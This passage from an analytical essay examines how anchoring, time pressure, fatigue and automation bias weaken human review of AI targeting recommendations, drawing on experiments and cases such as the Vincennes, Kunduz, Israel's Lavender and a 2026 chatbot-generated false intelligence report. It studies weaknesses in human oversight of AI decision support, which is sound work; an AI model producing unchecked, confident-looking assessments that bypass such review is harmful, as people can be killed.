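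Dorsey describes several ways this could happen. One is anchoring, in which an initial figure influences later estimates too much. If the software predicts one death and the major then notices the two parked cars, the major may raise the estimate to two, when a fresh look would have suggested a family of six. Another is deskilling, in which commanders who repeatedly follow recommendations lose practice in making the judgement themselves. Figures may also make it easier to think of civilians as data points. Drawing on conversations with senior military legal advisers, Dorsey adds that proportionality is meant to be difficult because so much is at stake. A tool that makes the decision feel easy may therefore remove a difficulty the law relies on.

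There is good evidence for anchoring in general. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of UN members were African countries. The median guess was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65, although the number was plainly irrelevant. Officers deciding about lives might take more care than people guessing at trivia, but they also have more reason to take the anchor seriously, because it comes from a system built to estimate casualties.

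However, unaided human estimates are also poor. In 2000 Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared experts' predictions with those of statistical rules. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts were clearly better in only a small minority of the studies. Judgements of proportionality seem no more dependable. In 2020 Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues published experiments in which military officers and academic experts on the ethics and law of war judged how much civilian harm a given military advantage could justify. Their answers varied widely. If whether a family is put at risk depends on which officer is on duty, replacing that officer's judgement with a number may not make the decision much worse.

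This reply is convincing about estimating harm. A model that uses building plans and recent phone activity may well predict deaths better than a major looking at a roof, and Dorsey accepts that such tools can sometimes help protect civilians. Dorsey also goes too far in suggesting that algorithms leave no room for uncertainty, since a program can report a range of expected deaths, such as zero to seven, or flag that its census data are nine years old.

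The reply is much weaker on whether the expected harm is excessive. Disagreement among experts does not show that a model would judge this better, because there is no agreed set of correct answers to train or test it on. A fixed cut-off would make commanders more consistent, but if it were too high, they would all make the same mistake. It therefore makes sense to have software estimate deaths and a person judge whether the harm is excessive. Ideally, that person should make a rough estimate of deaths before seeing the software's.

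### The report about the Chinese ship

During the war with Iran in spring 2026, a false intelligence report circulated across the US military, stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The military planned to board the ship, and the software was a chatbot rather than a targeting system. But the officials had a problem much like the major's, since they had to decide whether to use force on the basis of an assessment that AI had helped to produce.

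According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence about a Chinese ship's manifest, which lists its cargo. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst had AI write up the result in the usual format of an intelligence report, and the military began preparing to intercept the ship.

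Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces CNN's passage on what each of its four anonymous sources confirmed. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of these two and a third source said military planes were in the air. Officials "dug deeper" into the report only just before the operation was due, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called the operation off. One source said the report "almost started a war", though nobody can know how China would have responded to a boarding.

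Preparing to intercept the ship was not irrational in itself, because delay could have been very dangerous if the report was true, and the officials could still stop the operation while they checked. But hardly any ships carry parts for nuclear weapons, so even a fairly reliable way of identifying such cargo would produce mostly false alarms, as in the example of the 10,000 men. A mistake could also have led to a clash with China, so it was very important to check the report early, before planes took off.

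The report's format may have delayed the check. Schuler notes that it apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Experienced officers trust such documents because an analyst has normally weighed the sources and judged how certain the conclusion is. AI can now produce the format without that work, so the format is no longer a reliable sign that the work was done. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question where their data came from. With AI, she said, "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment", and the origin of the data is much harder to see.

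By the reasonable commander standard, officials who did not know that a chatbot had identified the cargo may have been justified in believing the report at first. The analyst, who did know, is harder to excuse. Under the law of naval warfare, a state at war may stop and search a neutral merchant ship if it has reasonable grounds for suspicion, and a chatbot's unchecked reading of a manifest would be weak grounds for suspicion.

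Important details are still missing. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so the claim that the report was "entirely false" rests on one anonymous source. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), it was unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one, although a former senior official said the two do not necessarily differ much. The accounts do not include the analyst's question or the chatbot's exact answer. The chatbot may have invented the identification, misread an ambiguous item, or added a warning that the analyst left out. Keating considers the episode an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That is plausible, but if the analyst left out a warning, the main fault was not excessive trust in the machine.

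It is also unclear from the accounts why the officials rechecked the report. A rule may have required them to verify intelligence before any boarding, in which case the safeguard worked, though very late. But if one person happened to have doubts, the operation might have gone ahead with someone else on duty. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and US Central Command had not responded to a request for comment when The Straits Times published *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN reported that the US military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, so the officials may have had no routine check to rely on.

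## Time pressure and the speed of targeting

The officials preparing to board the Chinese ship discovered the chatbot's mistake because they had time to check the report. Many targeting decisions allow less time. In the farm case, a second look by drone might take ten minutes, but the major may have only two minutes before the truck drives off or a superior wants an answer.

Time pressure is the gap between the time a task needs and the time available. It differs from workload, which is how much a person has to deal with, and from stress, which is a person's physical and emotional reaction to a threat or demand. A major who has two minutes to decide a single case is under severe time pressure despite a light workload. With forty routine cases and a whole night, the same major would have a heavy workload but might have enough time for each case. Software that gathers evidence reduces the time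 needed, but the pressure does not ease if commanders cut the time available by the same amount.

### What people do when time is short

In 1988 Payne, Bettman and Johnson asked people to choose between gambles and found that under moderate time pressure they worked faster and looked at somewhat less information. Under severe pressure they also switched to simpler ways of choosing. Someone approving targets in a hurry would probably open fewer images, skip the second source and accept the first explanation that fits.

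When time pressure ends a search early, the conclusion it makes least reliable is that no civilians are present, which many strikes depend on. Someone looking for a launcher can stop on seeing one, but establishing that a house contains no civilians requires looking everywhere in it.

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, tested the effect with X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a gun or a knife. The 45 novice participants had five or ten seconds for each image. After a brief glimpse of the whole bag, they could see only a small part at a time through a window they moved with a mouse, which let the researchers record how much of the bag they examined. In half the trials, a computer aid showed a red signal for a weapon or a green one for no weapon. The aid was right 85% of the time, with eight false alarms and one missed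 weapon in every 60 images.

Participants with ten seconds correctly judged 90.4% of the images, and those with five seconds correctly judged 83.7%. Most of the difference came from missed weapons. The five-second group's accuracy was 9.4 percentage points lower on bags with a weapon, but only 4.0 points lower on bags without one. The researchers counted a failure to answer in time as "no weapon", which may explain some of the misses. When a bag contained no weapon, the five-second group examined less of it. Participants also ended these searches earlier when they had the aid.

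The aid did not improve accuracy, which was 88.3% without it and 86.3% with it, probably because it was slightly worse at the task than the average participant. On a measure of how well someone can tell the two kinds of bag apart, the aid alone scored 2.59, while people with ten seconds scored 2.81 and people with five seconds scored 1.96. The five-second group might therefore have done better by following the aid more closely, but the researchers found no sign that they relied on it more than the others did. Earlier experiments by Rice and colleagues, with much tighter time limits, did find greater reliance under pressure, which sometimes improved people's performance. Time pressure does not always lead to automation bias, and relying on a machine in a hurry can be sensible if the machine is good enough.

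Hurried participants also depended more on their expectations. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons were in one quarter of the image. People given five seconds were 4.8 points more accurate when the weapon was in that quarter, while those given ten seconds were equally accurate wherever it was.

Officers reviewing strikes would probably also miss things when a search is cut short, but the study's percentages would not apply to them. The participants were not professionals, nobody's life depended on their answers, and weapons were far more common than in real luggage.

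In an experiment published by Ahituv, Igbaria and Sella in 1998, Israeli Air Force commanders played a simulation game. Complete information generally improved their performance, but mid-level field commanders usually did no better with it when they were short of time. Extra data on an officer's screen might also fail to help if the officer had no time to read it.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Iran and Iraq were at war, and American warships were protecting merchant shipping in the Persian Gulf. A year earlier an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, so captains in the Gulf knew that waiting too long could get their crews killed. The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a computerised air-defence system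 that tracks aircraft and guides missiles. Its crew had to judge a threat from what a machine displayed, much as users of AI decision support do, although Aegis was not AI in the modern sense.

That morning the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. Iran Air Flight 655 took off late for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, it appeared on the ship's radar at 10:17, and the crew began sending radio warnings at 10:19. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter on an attack run. At about 10:24 the ship fired two missiles.

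Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which produced the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team examined Aegis's recorded data, which contradicted much of what the crew remembered. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the findings also contradicted the first public account by Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Snopes, a fact-checking site, describes a further discrepancy over the transponder, which transmits an aircraft's identifying code.

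| | What the inquiry found | What the crew believed or Crowe first announced |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing | Diving |
| Speed | 400 to 475 mph | More than 500 mph |
| Transponder | Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use | Mode II, a military code |
| Route | Inside the civilian air corridor | Outside it |

The crew also misread the airliner's silence as a sign of aggression. They reportedly called it seven times on emergency frequencies but never on the air traffic control frequencies, where a civilian pilot was most likely to respond. The UN's civil aviation agency found that the crew had addressed their calls to an Iranian F-14, so the airliner's pilots may not have realised that the warnings were for them.

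Kahn and colleagues use the case to show that rejecting a machine's output can be as harmful as trusting it too much. In their account, Aegis correctly identified an airliner, and the crew, under extreme stress, replaced this with an incorrect judgement. The correct data were available, as they say, but Aegis did not label the aircraft an airliner. The crew had to infer that from a rising altitude and a code that either a civilian or a military aircraft could have sent. The altitude appeared as a number on a small display, so an operator had to compare successive readings to see whether the aircraft was climbing. This takes only seconds, but hurried people tend to skip such checks.

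Fogarty estimated that Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The gunboats occupied much of his attention, which left him little time to verify what his team told him. The crew was short of time, overloaded and under stress, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. A 1992 thesis, available on The Black Vault, a website for declassified documents, argues for considering organisational causes as well as stress. The captain of the USS *Sides*, a nearby frigate, also tracked the aircraft and concluded that it was no threat. He had about as long to decide as Rogers but was not in a gun battle, which suggests that time pressure alone does not explain the mistake.

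Expectation probably mattered too. The crew expected an attack and so was readiest to see one, just as the hurried screeners did best when the weapon was in its usual place.

### How fast targeting has become

Rogers had to respond to an aircraft that was flying towards his ship. In much AI-supported targeting, by contrast, the attacker sets the pace.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Using the software, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. This comparison is between an exercise and a war, and it measures efficiency, so it does not show whether the smaller cell made more or fewer mistakes. Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an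 hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people divided that work equally and nobody checked anyone else's, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a total of 13,000 by the end of the first month.

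A thousand targets in 24 hours is one about every 86 seconds, but people may have had much longer to consider each one. Planners can prepare targets long before a war, and several teams can review different targets at the same time. If each target needed four hours of a team's time, six teams working around the clock could review 1,000 in the four weeks before the first strike.

The pace after the first day is more informative, because planners are less likely to have prepared all the later targets in peacetime. US forces struck about 12,000 more targets in the rest of the month, about 400 a day. To give each target four hours, the military would have needed about 67 teams working continuously. With 20 teams, each target would have received a little over an hour. Outsiders cannot tell how long the reviews took without knowing how many people reviewed targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US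 official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time for review was "exceedingly small", but gave no figure. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September doubted whether human approval was enough to ensure control.

Preparing targets early relieves time pressure, but the information may be out of date by the time of the strike. Press reports have linked this problem to the bombing of a school in Minab on the first day of the war. A prepared target still needs a fresh check shortly before the strike, when time is shortest.

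Israel said it had struck 3,600 targets in Gaza in the first 100 hours of its air campaign, or 36 an hour. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott (2024) guessed that perhaps ten military lawyers were assessing targets at any one time. If they had reviewed every target during those hours, with one lawyer per target, they would have had about 17 minutes for each. Elliott doubted that such a small group could review targets carefully at that pace, especially so soon after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, although some of the targets had probably been known for years.

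Cox, a former military lawyer who had taken part in thousands of such reviews, replied in a comment under the article that not every target needs a lawyer's review. He preferred to train commanders and staff to make most legal decisions themselves and bring him the doubtful cases. That addresses the point about lawyers, but commanders would still need time to decide.

Elliott and Cox also disagreed about saving time by merging steps. Two Israeli academics had described a tool called Fire Factory as combining target development with capabilities analysis. Elliott considered this dangerous because it removes a barrier between the people who identify targets and the people who choose how to attack them. Cox replied that the two groups already work side by side, and that separating them would put more civilians at risk. The groups can work together and still keep independent checks, as long as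 the staff choosing the weapon can question the choice of target. They may never have a reason to question it if software passes the target straight from one step to the next.

### The dispute over twenty seconds

The best-known claim about hurried review concerns Israel's Lavender system. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* reported that officers had often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its output. In an extract in Longreads (2024), one source said that people normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male.

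The IDF replied in a statement to the *Guardian* that the supposed system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Elliott points out that the military did not explicitly deny the twenty-second figure. Kahn and colleagues consider the early reports that operators had only seconds "likely incorrect". They cite a *Washington Post* investigation, republished in the NZ Herald, which reported that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours.

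The investigation only partly supports them, however. Two people told the *Post* that the military had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but reduced this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only check was whether the target was male. *+972* reported the same thing, but its source and the *Post*'s are both anonymous and could be the same person.

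The *New York Times* investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) suggests why the accounts differ. At least eight officers said that the amount of checking varied from unit to unit. Some officers would confirm a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, a listing by Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was its policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

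Reviews probably took seconds in some cases and hours in others. A figure from one anonymous source cannot establish what Israeli practice was as a whole, but the *Post*'s three-minute minimum does not refute it, because the same article describes attacks made without any corroboration. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the Israeli systems. It judges from the available evidence that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

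What reviewers check matters as much as how long they take. In the earlier classifier example, all 10,000 people in the district were men, so checking that each target was male would have cleared none of the 980 whom the software wrongly flagged, even if each check had taken five minutes. Extra time helps only if reviewers use it to look for evidence that could prove the software wrong, as the officers who listened to phone calls did.

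The pace also affected estimates of civilian harm. Israeli officers could find out who was still in a building by tracing the phones of its known prewar residents, but this sometimes took more than an hour. Kingsley reports that early in the war they often lacked the time or resources to do this, particularly when the target was a low-ranking militant. They relied instead on a model that used phone signals to estimate how many people had left each neighbourhood, and assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as its neighbourhood.

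Because there were so many attacks, hours often passed between this estimate and the strike. In November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer seven hours after officers had last checked where he was and who was with him. He had left, and the strike killed two women. Choosing targets faster achieves little if the information about them goes out of date before the strike.

### What happens to the time saved

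Supporters of AI decision support argue that it gives people more time to think. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the founding director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, as saying that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. At that ratio, an hour's work on a target included less than two minutes of analysis. If software made gathering ten times faster, analysts who still spent an hour on each target would have about 54 minutes for analysis. If they instead analysed each target for only as long as before, they could finish almost eight an hour, but would judge each one no more carefully.

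In Gaza, the Israeli military seems to have used much of the time saved to produce more targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that analysts could find 50 new targets a year there before Gospel, which then produced 100 a day. Five officers told the *New York Times* that after the air force had worked through much of its existing target list in the first days of the war, superiors encouraged many intelligence officers to propose a certain number of targets each day. Before the war, Yossi Sariel, who led Israel's signals intelligence unit, wrote that AI could "blast open" the "human bottleneck" in finding targets.

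The demand for targets came from commanders rather than the software. On 7 October the military leadership authorised mid-ranking officers to attack even the lowest-ranking fighters and to risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike. This added thousands of targets that had not been a priority in earlier wars. Commanders also gave several elite units more time to find a small number of important targets, while most units had very little time to draw up much longer lists. Commanders could have given those units more time too, but they would have had to accept fewer strikes.

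Striking quickly can be worthwhile because a launcher that escapes may be used to kill people the next day. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the *Post* that destroying enemy capabilities faster makes a war shorter and less deadly. The war with Iran has so far given this argument little support. In July the American commander there reportedly said that his forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets, but the conflict was still going on in late November. Feldstein thinks that leaders mistook speed and scale for victory. One war cannot settle the question, since it might have gone worse with slower targeting. Even if Misztal is right about launchers, his argument is weaker for a low-ranking fighter at home with his family, because an hour's delay would often do little harm and might reveal who else was in the house.

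A targeting staff could test Cukor's claim by recording how long people spend reviewing each target before and after the software arrives. If the software gives them more time for judgement, the review time per target should rise. But the Army's stated goal for Maven is a number of decisions per hour, which units can reach more easily by spending less time reviewing each target.

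## Fatigue and confidence in one's own judgement

Extra review time helps little if the reviewer is too tired to use it. The major in the farm case is on night duty, and people on deployment are often short of sleep. According to *Sleep and PTSD in the Military Forces*, US Navy personnel in Afghanistan reported sleeping an average of 5.9 hours a day, and those who slept less were more likely to report an error that had affected the mission.

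### Kinds of fatigue

Sleep loss builds up with hours awake and over successive short nights. Time on task has a separate effect, and even a well-rested person tends to miss more after hours at the same screen. The body's daily clock lowers alertness in the early morning, even in people who slept during the day. Boredom sets in when there is too little to do, such as when an operator monitors a system that is nearly always right. A major late in a quiet shift at four in the morning, after a week of short nights, could suffer from all of these at once. A short walk might relieve the boredom but would not make up for the lost sleep.

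Broken sleep does not make up for lost sleep. *The Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance During Continuous Combat Operations*, a US Army review from the 1990s by Belenky, Penetar and colleagues, describes a 1987 experiment in which a tone disturbed sleeping volunteers every two or three minutes. The volunteers slept for a nearly normal total time, but the sleep did not restore their alertness or performance the next day. Belenky and colleagues suspected that this was why commanders who napped for four hours in a corner of a noisy operations centre woke up feeling no better.

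They also found that during two-week exercises in California, soldiers in squads and vehicle crews slept seven to eight hours a night, while those at battalion and brigade level, where staffs plan and approve much of the fighting, slept little more than four. Towards the end, the senior people were "droning", a Ranger School term for responding when challenged but struggling to grasp the situation or act on one's own initiative.

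### What soldiers lose without sleep

Most of the experiments on sleep-deprived soldiers are decades old and involved no AI. Belenky and colleagues report that the amount of useful mental work a person can do falls by about a quarter for every 24 hours awake, usually because people slow down to stay accurate. A tired officer therefore needs more time for each case, which makes any time pressure worse. In a 1987 British study, soldiers who had gone 90 hours without sleep hit a fixed target as consistently as when rested, but their performance fell to less than a tenth of its normal level when targets popped up at random.

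The experiment most relevant to targeting dates from 1981. Banderet and colleagues had five-person artillery teams from the 82nd Airborne Division work through a simulated battle for 36 hours. The teams calculated how to aim the guns, kept a map of the situation up to date, and used it to check that a target was not a hospital, school or church. After about 24 hours they stopped updating the map. Early in the simulation they had questioned a request to fire on a hospital, but later they fired on such targets "without hesitation". Their calculations remained accurate throughout, so checking those alone would not have revealed the problem.

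Newer results on shooting decisions are mixed. *The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers*, a systematic review, includes a 2019 experiment with 15 soldiers who slept two hours a night. They made more errors in telling friend from foe under a heavy mental load but hit the foes as accurately as before. *A virtual reality test to evaluate dismounted soldiers’ cognitive and psychomotor performance*, published in January 2026, tested special operations personnel on when to shoot and did not confirm the expected effect of sleep deprivation.

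Sleep loss may also change how officers reason about right and wrong. In 2010 Olsen and colleagues tested how much weight military cadets put on general moral principles, as opposed to personal interest or existing rules. Scores fell after five nights of 2.5 hours' sleep, and fell most among the cadets who had scored highest when rested. *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work* found a similar but much smaller change in people working nights, who also relied more on existing norms. An officer in that state might ask whether the expected deaths are below the cut-off value and not whether they are excessive. This is an extrapolation, because the test measures which reasons people consider important, not what they would do. *Battlefield ethics training* cites another experiment in which sleep loss slowed moral decisions without making them worse.

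### Knowing when one may be wrong

Psychologists use the term metacognitive sensitivity for how well a person's confidence tracks whether they are right. For example, two officers might each judge 80 out of 100 cases correctly. If one feels unsure about most of the 20 mistakes and sure about most of the rest, while the other feels equally sure about all 100, only the first can tell which cases need another look. Poor metacognitive sensitivity is different from overconfidence, because someone can be too confident in general and still be less confident when wrong.

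*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) measured how fatigue affected performance and confidence in 36 active-duty US personnel formally trained to find threats on the seabed. The participants stayed awake for about 24 hours without caffeine and searched sonar images in four sessions, at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. In three sessions, software drew a dashed circle around possible targets, and participants accepted or rejected each one. Everyone did one of the two daytime sessions without the software, so that the researchers could see whether it helped. Like the systems in service, the software missed some targets and circled some harmless objects. Participants rated their confidence in each detection from 1 to 5.

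The software did not help alert people, who found 79.4% of the main targets with it and 78.7% without it. The next table shows their results with the software as they grew tired.

| | Daytime | 12:30 a.m. | 7 a.m. next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets found | 79% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| False-alarm rate | 82.1% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Confidence in false alarms (1–5) | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.46 |
| Metacognitive sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
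| Trust in the software (1–7) | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |
| Minutes taken | 103 | 84 | 73 |

The false-alarm rates look very high partly because they exclude the empty seabed that participants correctly ignored. Metacognitive sensitivity here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct detection received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen false alarm, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means that confidence separated the two perfectly, and 0.5 means that it did no better than chance.

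Tired participants detected targets as well as before. Their confidence in correct detections stayed at about 3.6, but they became more confident in their false alarms. They said they trusted the software less but kept accepting about a quarter of its wrong cues.

The evidence for the rise in false confidence is only moderate. The data were about three times as likely if confidence had changed as if it had not. The tired sessions also came later, so practice or eagerness to finish may have played a part. Because nobody worked without the software when tired, the study cannot show whether the software's cues kept detection steady or contributed to the false confidence. Smith and colleagues think expertise and practice explain the steady detection, since trained personnel in their earlier study had also performed steadily overnight without cues.

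Even a moderate effect would matter where an approver's doubt is the safeguard. Suppose an approver is initially inclined to accept 20 wrong recommendations in one night, but orders a second look whenever they feel unsure, and the second look always reveals the mistake. A rested approver who felt unsure about 15 of the 20 would let five bad strikes through. A tired one who felt unsure about only 10 would let through twice as many, even though their first impressions were no worse. The Navy already uses operators' confidence ratings to help decide what to send to confirm or neutralise a suspected threat. Even at the end of the study, however, participants were still much less confident in their false alarms than in their correct detections.

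Stress may affect confidence differently than fatigue does. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, military personnel threatened with an electric shock made shooting decisions sooner but with less confidence.

### Noticing what the automation missed

An approver may also need to notice something the software failed to flag, such as the displaced family at the farm. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of this with 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task. For half of them, the automation prevented collisions by itself, while for the other half it highlighted aircraft that might collide and left the decision to the student, much as decision support does. Both versions missed 6 of 30 conflicts, which the students had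 to catch. Every three minutes, the students rated how tired they felt.

In an earlier experiment with the fully automated version, the group had found that people who were not very tired took over faster as their fatigue increased. This odd result did not replicate. But when the researchers combined the data from both versions, the odds of catching a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.4 for each point that a student's fatigue rose above their own average. With a one-point rise, a student who normally caught 80% of the misses would catch about 74%. The effect was clear only among students who made the decisions themselves, though a formal comparison found no reliable difference between the versions.

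These students were tired from a few hours of work rather than a night without sleep, and those who felt tired also tended to feel overloaded. The failed replication is a reason not to rely heavily on any single experiment about fatigue and automation, including the one on sonar images.

### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The US inquiry counted at least 30 dead, while Doctors Without Borders (2016), which ran the hospital, put the number at 42. The crew mistook the hospital for a Taliban-held building about 400 metres away.

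The American special forces who requested the strike to support Afghan troops had been fighting "with little rest for almost four days", according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016). Their commander could not see the target and relied on a description from the Afghans, which a controller, the soldier who directs aircraft, passed on by radio.

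The gunship had taken off 69 minutes early without the list of protected sites, and then its data link failed. After an apparent missile attack, it moved several miles away, where its sensors were less accurate. The controller's coordinates were correct, but they now led the crew to an empty field, so the crew chose the nearest large compound, which was the hospital.

The crew did have doubts. They told the controller that the coordinates pointed to a field, and he confirmed the compound 15 seconds later. When the aircraft returned overhead, a crew member entered the coordinates again and found the right building. The crew asked for a description of the target, which roughly fitted the hospital too, and went back to the hospital, their first choice. One of them complained that the controller was "being very vague". They watched the hospital for 68 minutes without seeing anything hostile.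 According to the Pentagon's training slides on the case, *Lessons Learned Vignette*, their attempts to verify the target brought only an "affirmative", and they did not know that the controller could not see the target.

CENTCOM (2016), the US command for the region, concluded that fatigue contributed to the attack on the MSF hospital in Kunduz. Campbell (2015), in *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation*, wrote that the crew had "remained fixated" on the physical description even after the coordinates led to the right place. Sleep loss can have this kind of effect. Washington State University's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* describes an experiment in which 13 people who stayed awake for 62 hours became worse at adapting to new information. But the official summaries describe exhaustion in the ground force, not the aircrew, and do not estimate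 how much it mattered. A rested crew without the list of protected sites might have made the same mistake.

The hospital case shows that raising a doubt does not protect anyone if the person who responds has no better information. An approver who asks an analyst "Are you sure?" is in the same position as the crew if the analyst has seen only the software's output. However, no AI system recommended the hospital as a target, so the case cannot show how tired people treat an AI system's advice.

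### A Ranger's account

In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading US Army Rangers in the Afghan mountains, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos recalls that radio intercepts indicated the enemy was close, and that his snipers and then his machine-gun team reported seeing movement. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

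Ramos does not blame fatigue, and his account gives little reason to. All his sources agreed, so a rested officer might well have given the same order. A single decision, recalled 17 years later, also cannot show whether his confidence was less reliable than usual. He thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, though he opposes letting a machine make the decision. To do that, the system would have needed information that contradicted the reports, such as the positions of friendly troops. With only the intercepts and sightings, it would probably have pointed to the same conclusion.

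### Machines that do not tire

A recognition model scores the same image the same way at any hour, so software may help most when people are exhausted. The sonar study could not test this, but the older cases give it some support. The artillery teams stopped updating their map and checking it for hospitals, both of which a computer could do continuously. In Kunduz, the crew sent their headquarters the hospital's coordinates a minute before firing. The headquarters had access to the list of protected sites, which included the hospital, but nobody noticed the match. A simple program could have found it at once. CENTCOM says that aircraft now carry the list from take-off.

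In both of these examples, software would check a choice that people had made. In the farm case, the software proposes the target and the major has to check it, so the last safeguard is a person who can tire. Fatigue may be harder to avoid in small teams, since a targeting cell of 20 has fewer people to relieve one another than one of 2,000.

An automatic check can also protect only what someone has entered in the database. It could have saved the hospital, but the family at the farm is not in the database. The major would have to think of looking for them without a prompt, and the artillery teams stopped making unprompted checks after a day without sleep.

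## Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means relying too much on software, and it can lead to errors of omission and commission. In an error of omission, an officer approving a strike might overlook a family at a farm after coming to assume there is nothing to find when the software flags nothing. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output, for example by striking a farm truck because the screen labels it a launcher. Fatigue can also lead an officer to miss things the software did not flag, because a tired person may forget to look for them.

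People can also trust software too little and reject automated advice they should have followed. This is called algorithm aversion, and it can be just as deadly. If a program correctly warns that there are children in the house and the major dismisses the warning as a glitch, the children may die. The crew of the *Vincennes* likewise had correct data from Aegis and acted against it.

| | The software is right | The software is wrong |
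|---|---|---|
| **The person goes along with it** | Sound use: the major accepts that the truck is a launcher | Commission: the major strikes a farm truck. Omission: the major overlooks a family that no program flagged |
| **The person goes against it** | Possible aversion: the major dismisses a correct warning about children | Sound rejection: the major sees that the "launcher" is a tractor |

The ideal is calibrated reliance, which means following advice to the degree that its reliability justifies. Suppose a program's warnings about civilians are right 95% of the time and its labels for covered vehicles only 60% of the time. A calibrated user nearly always acts on the warnings but looks for other evidence before acting on a label. Even this user will sometimes follow a wrong warning or doubt a correct label. Researchers therefore cannot conclude from a single mistaken strike that the approver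 was biased. They need to observe many decisions and know how often the software was wrong.

### When it is reasonable to defer

An approver who cannot check the software's advice may be right to follow it, even when it turns out to be wrong. Suppose the software identifies 90% of covered vehicles correctly, while the approver, looking at the same vehicles, identifies only 60%. Over 100 vehicles, the approver would make 10 mistakes by always accepting the software's label and 40 by always relying on personal judgement. If nothing distinguishes the 10 wrong labels from the others, the approver will usually make things worse by overruling the software.

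The US Navy requires some of its best pilots to defer to automation. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick when a catapult launches them from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle that will clear the deck safely, and a pilot who tried to correct it would be more likely to crash. The flight manual instructs pilots to "attempt to remain out of the loop" while monitoring the launch closely.

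The Navy has good reason for this rule because launches resemble one another and everyone on deck can immediately see when one goes wrong. The major has no comparable record for the recognition software. A major who reasonably believed the label might still send a drone to check it before acting. Deference becomes a bias when the approver could have checked but did not, or had reason to know that the software was less reliable than it seemed.

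### How better software can let more mistakes through

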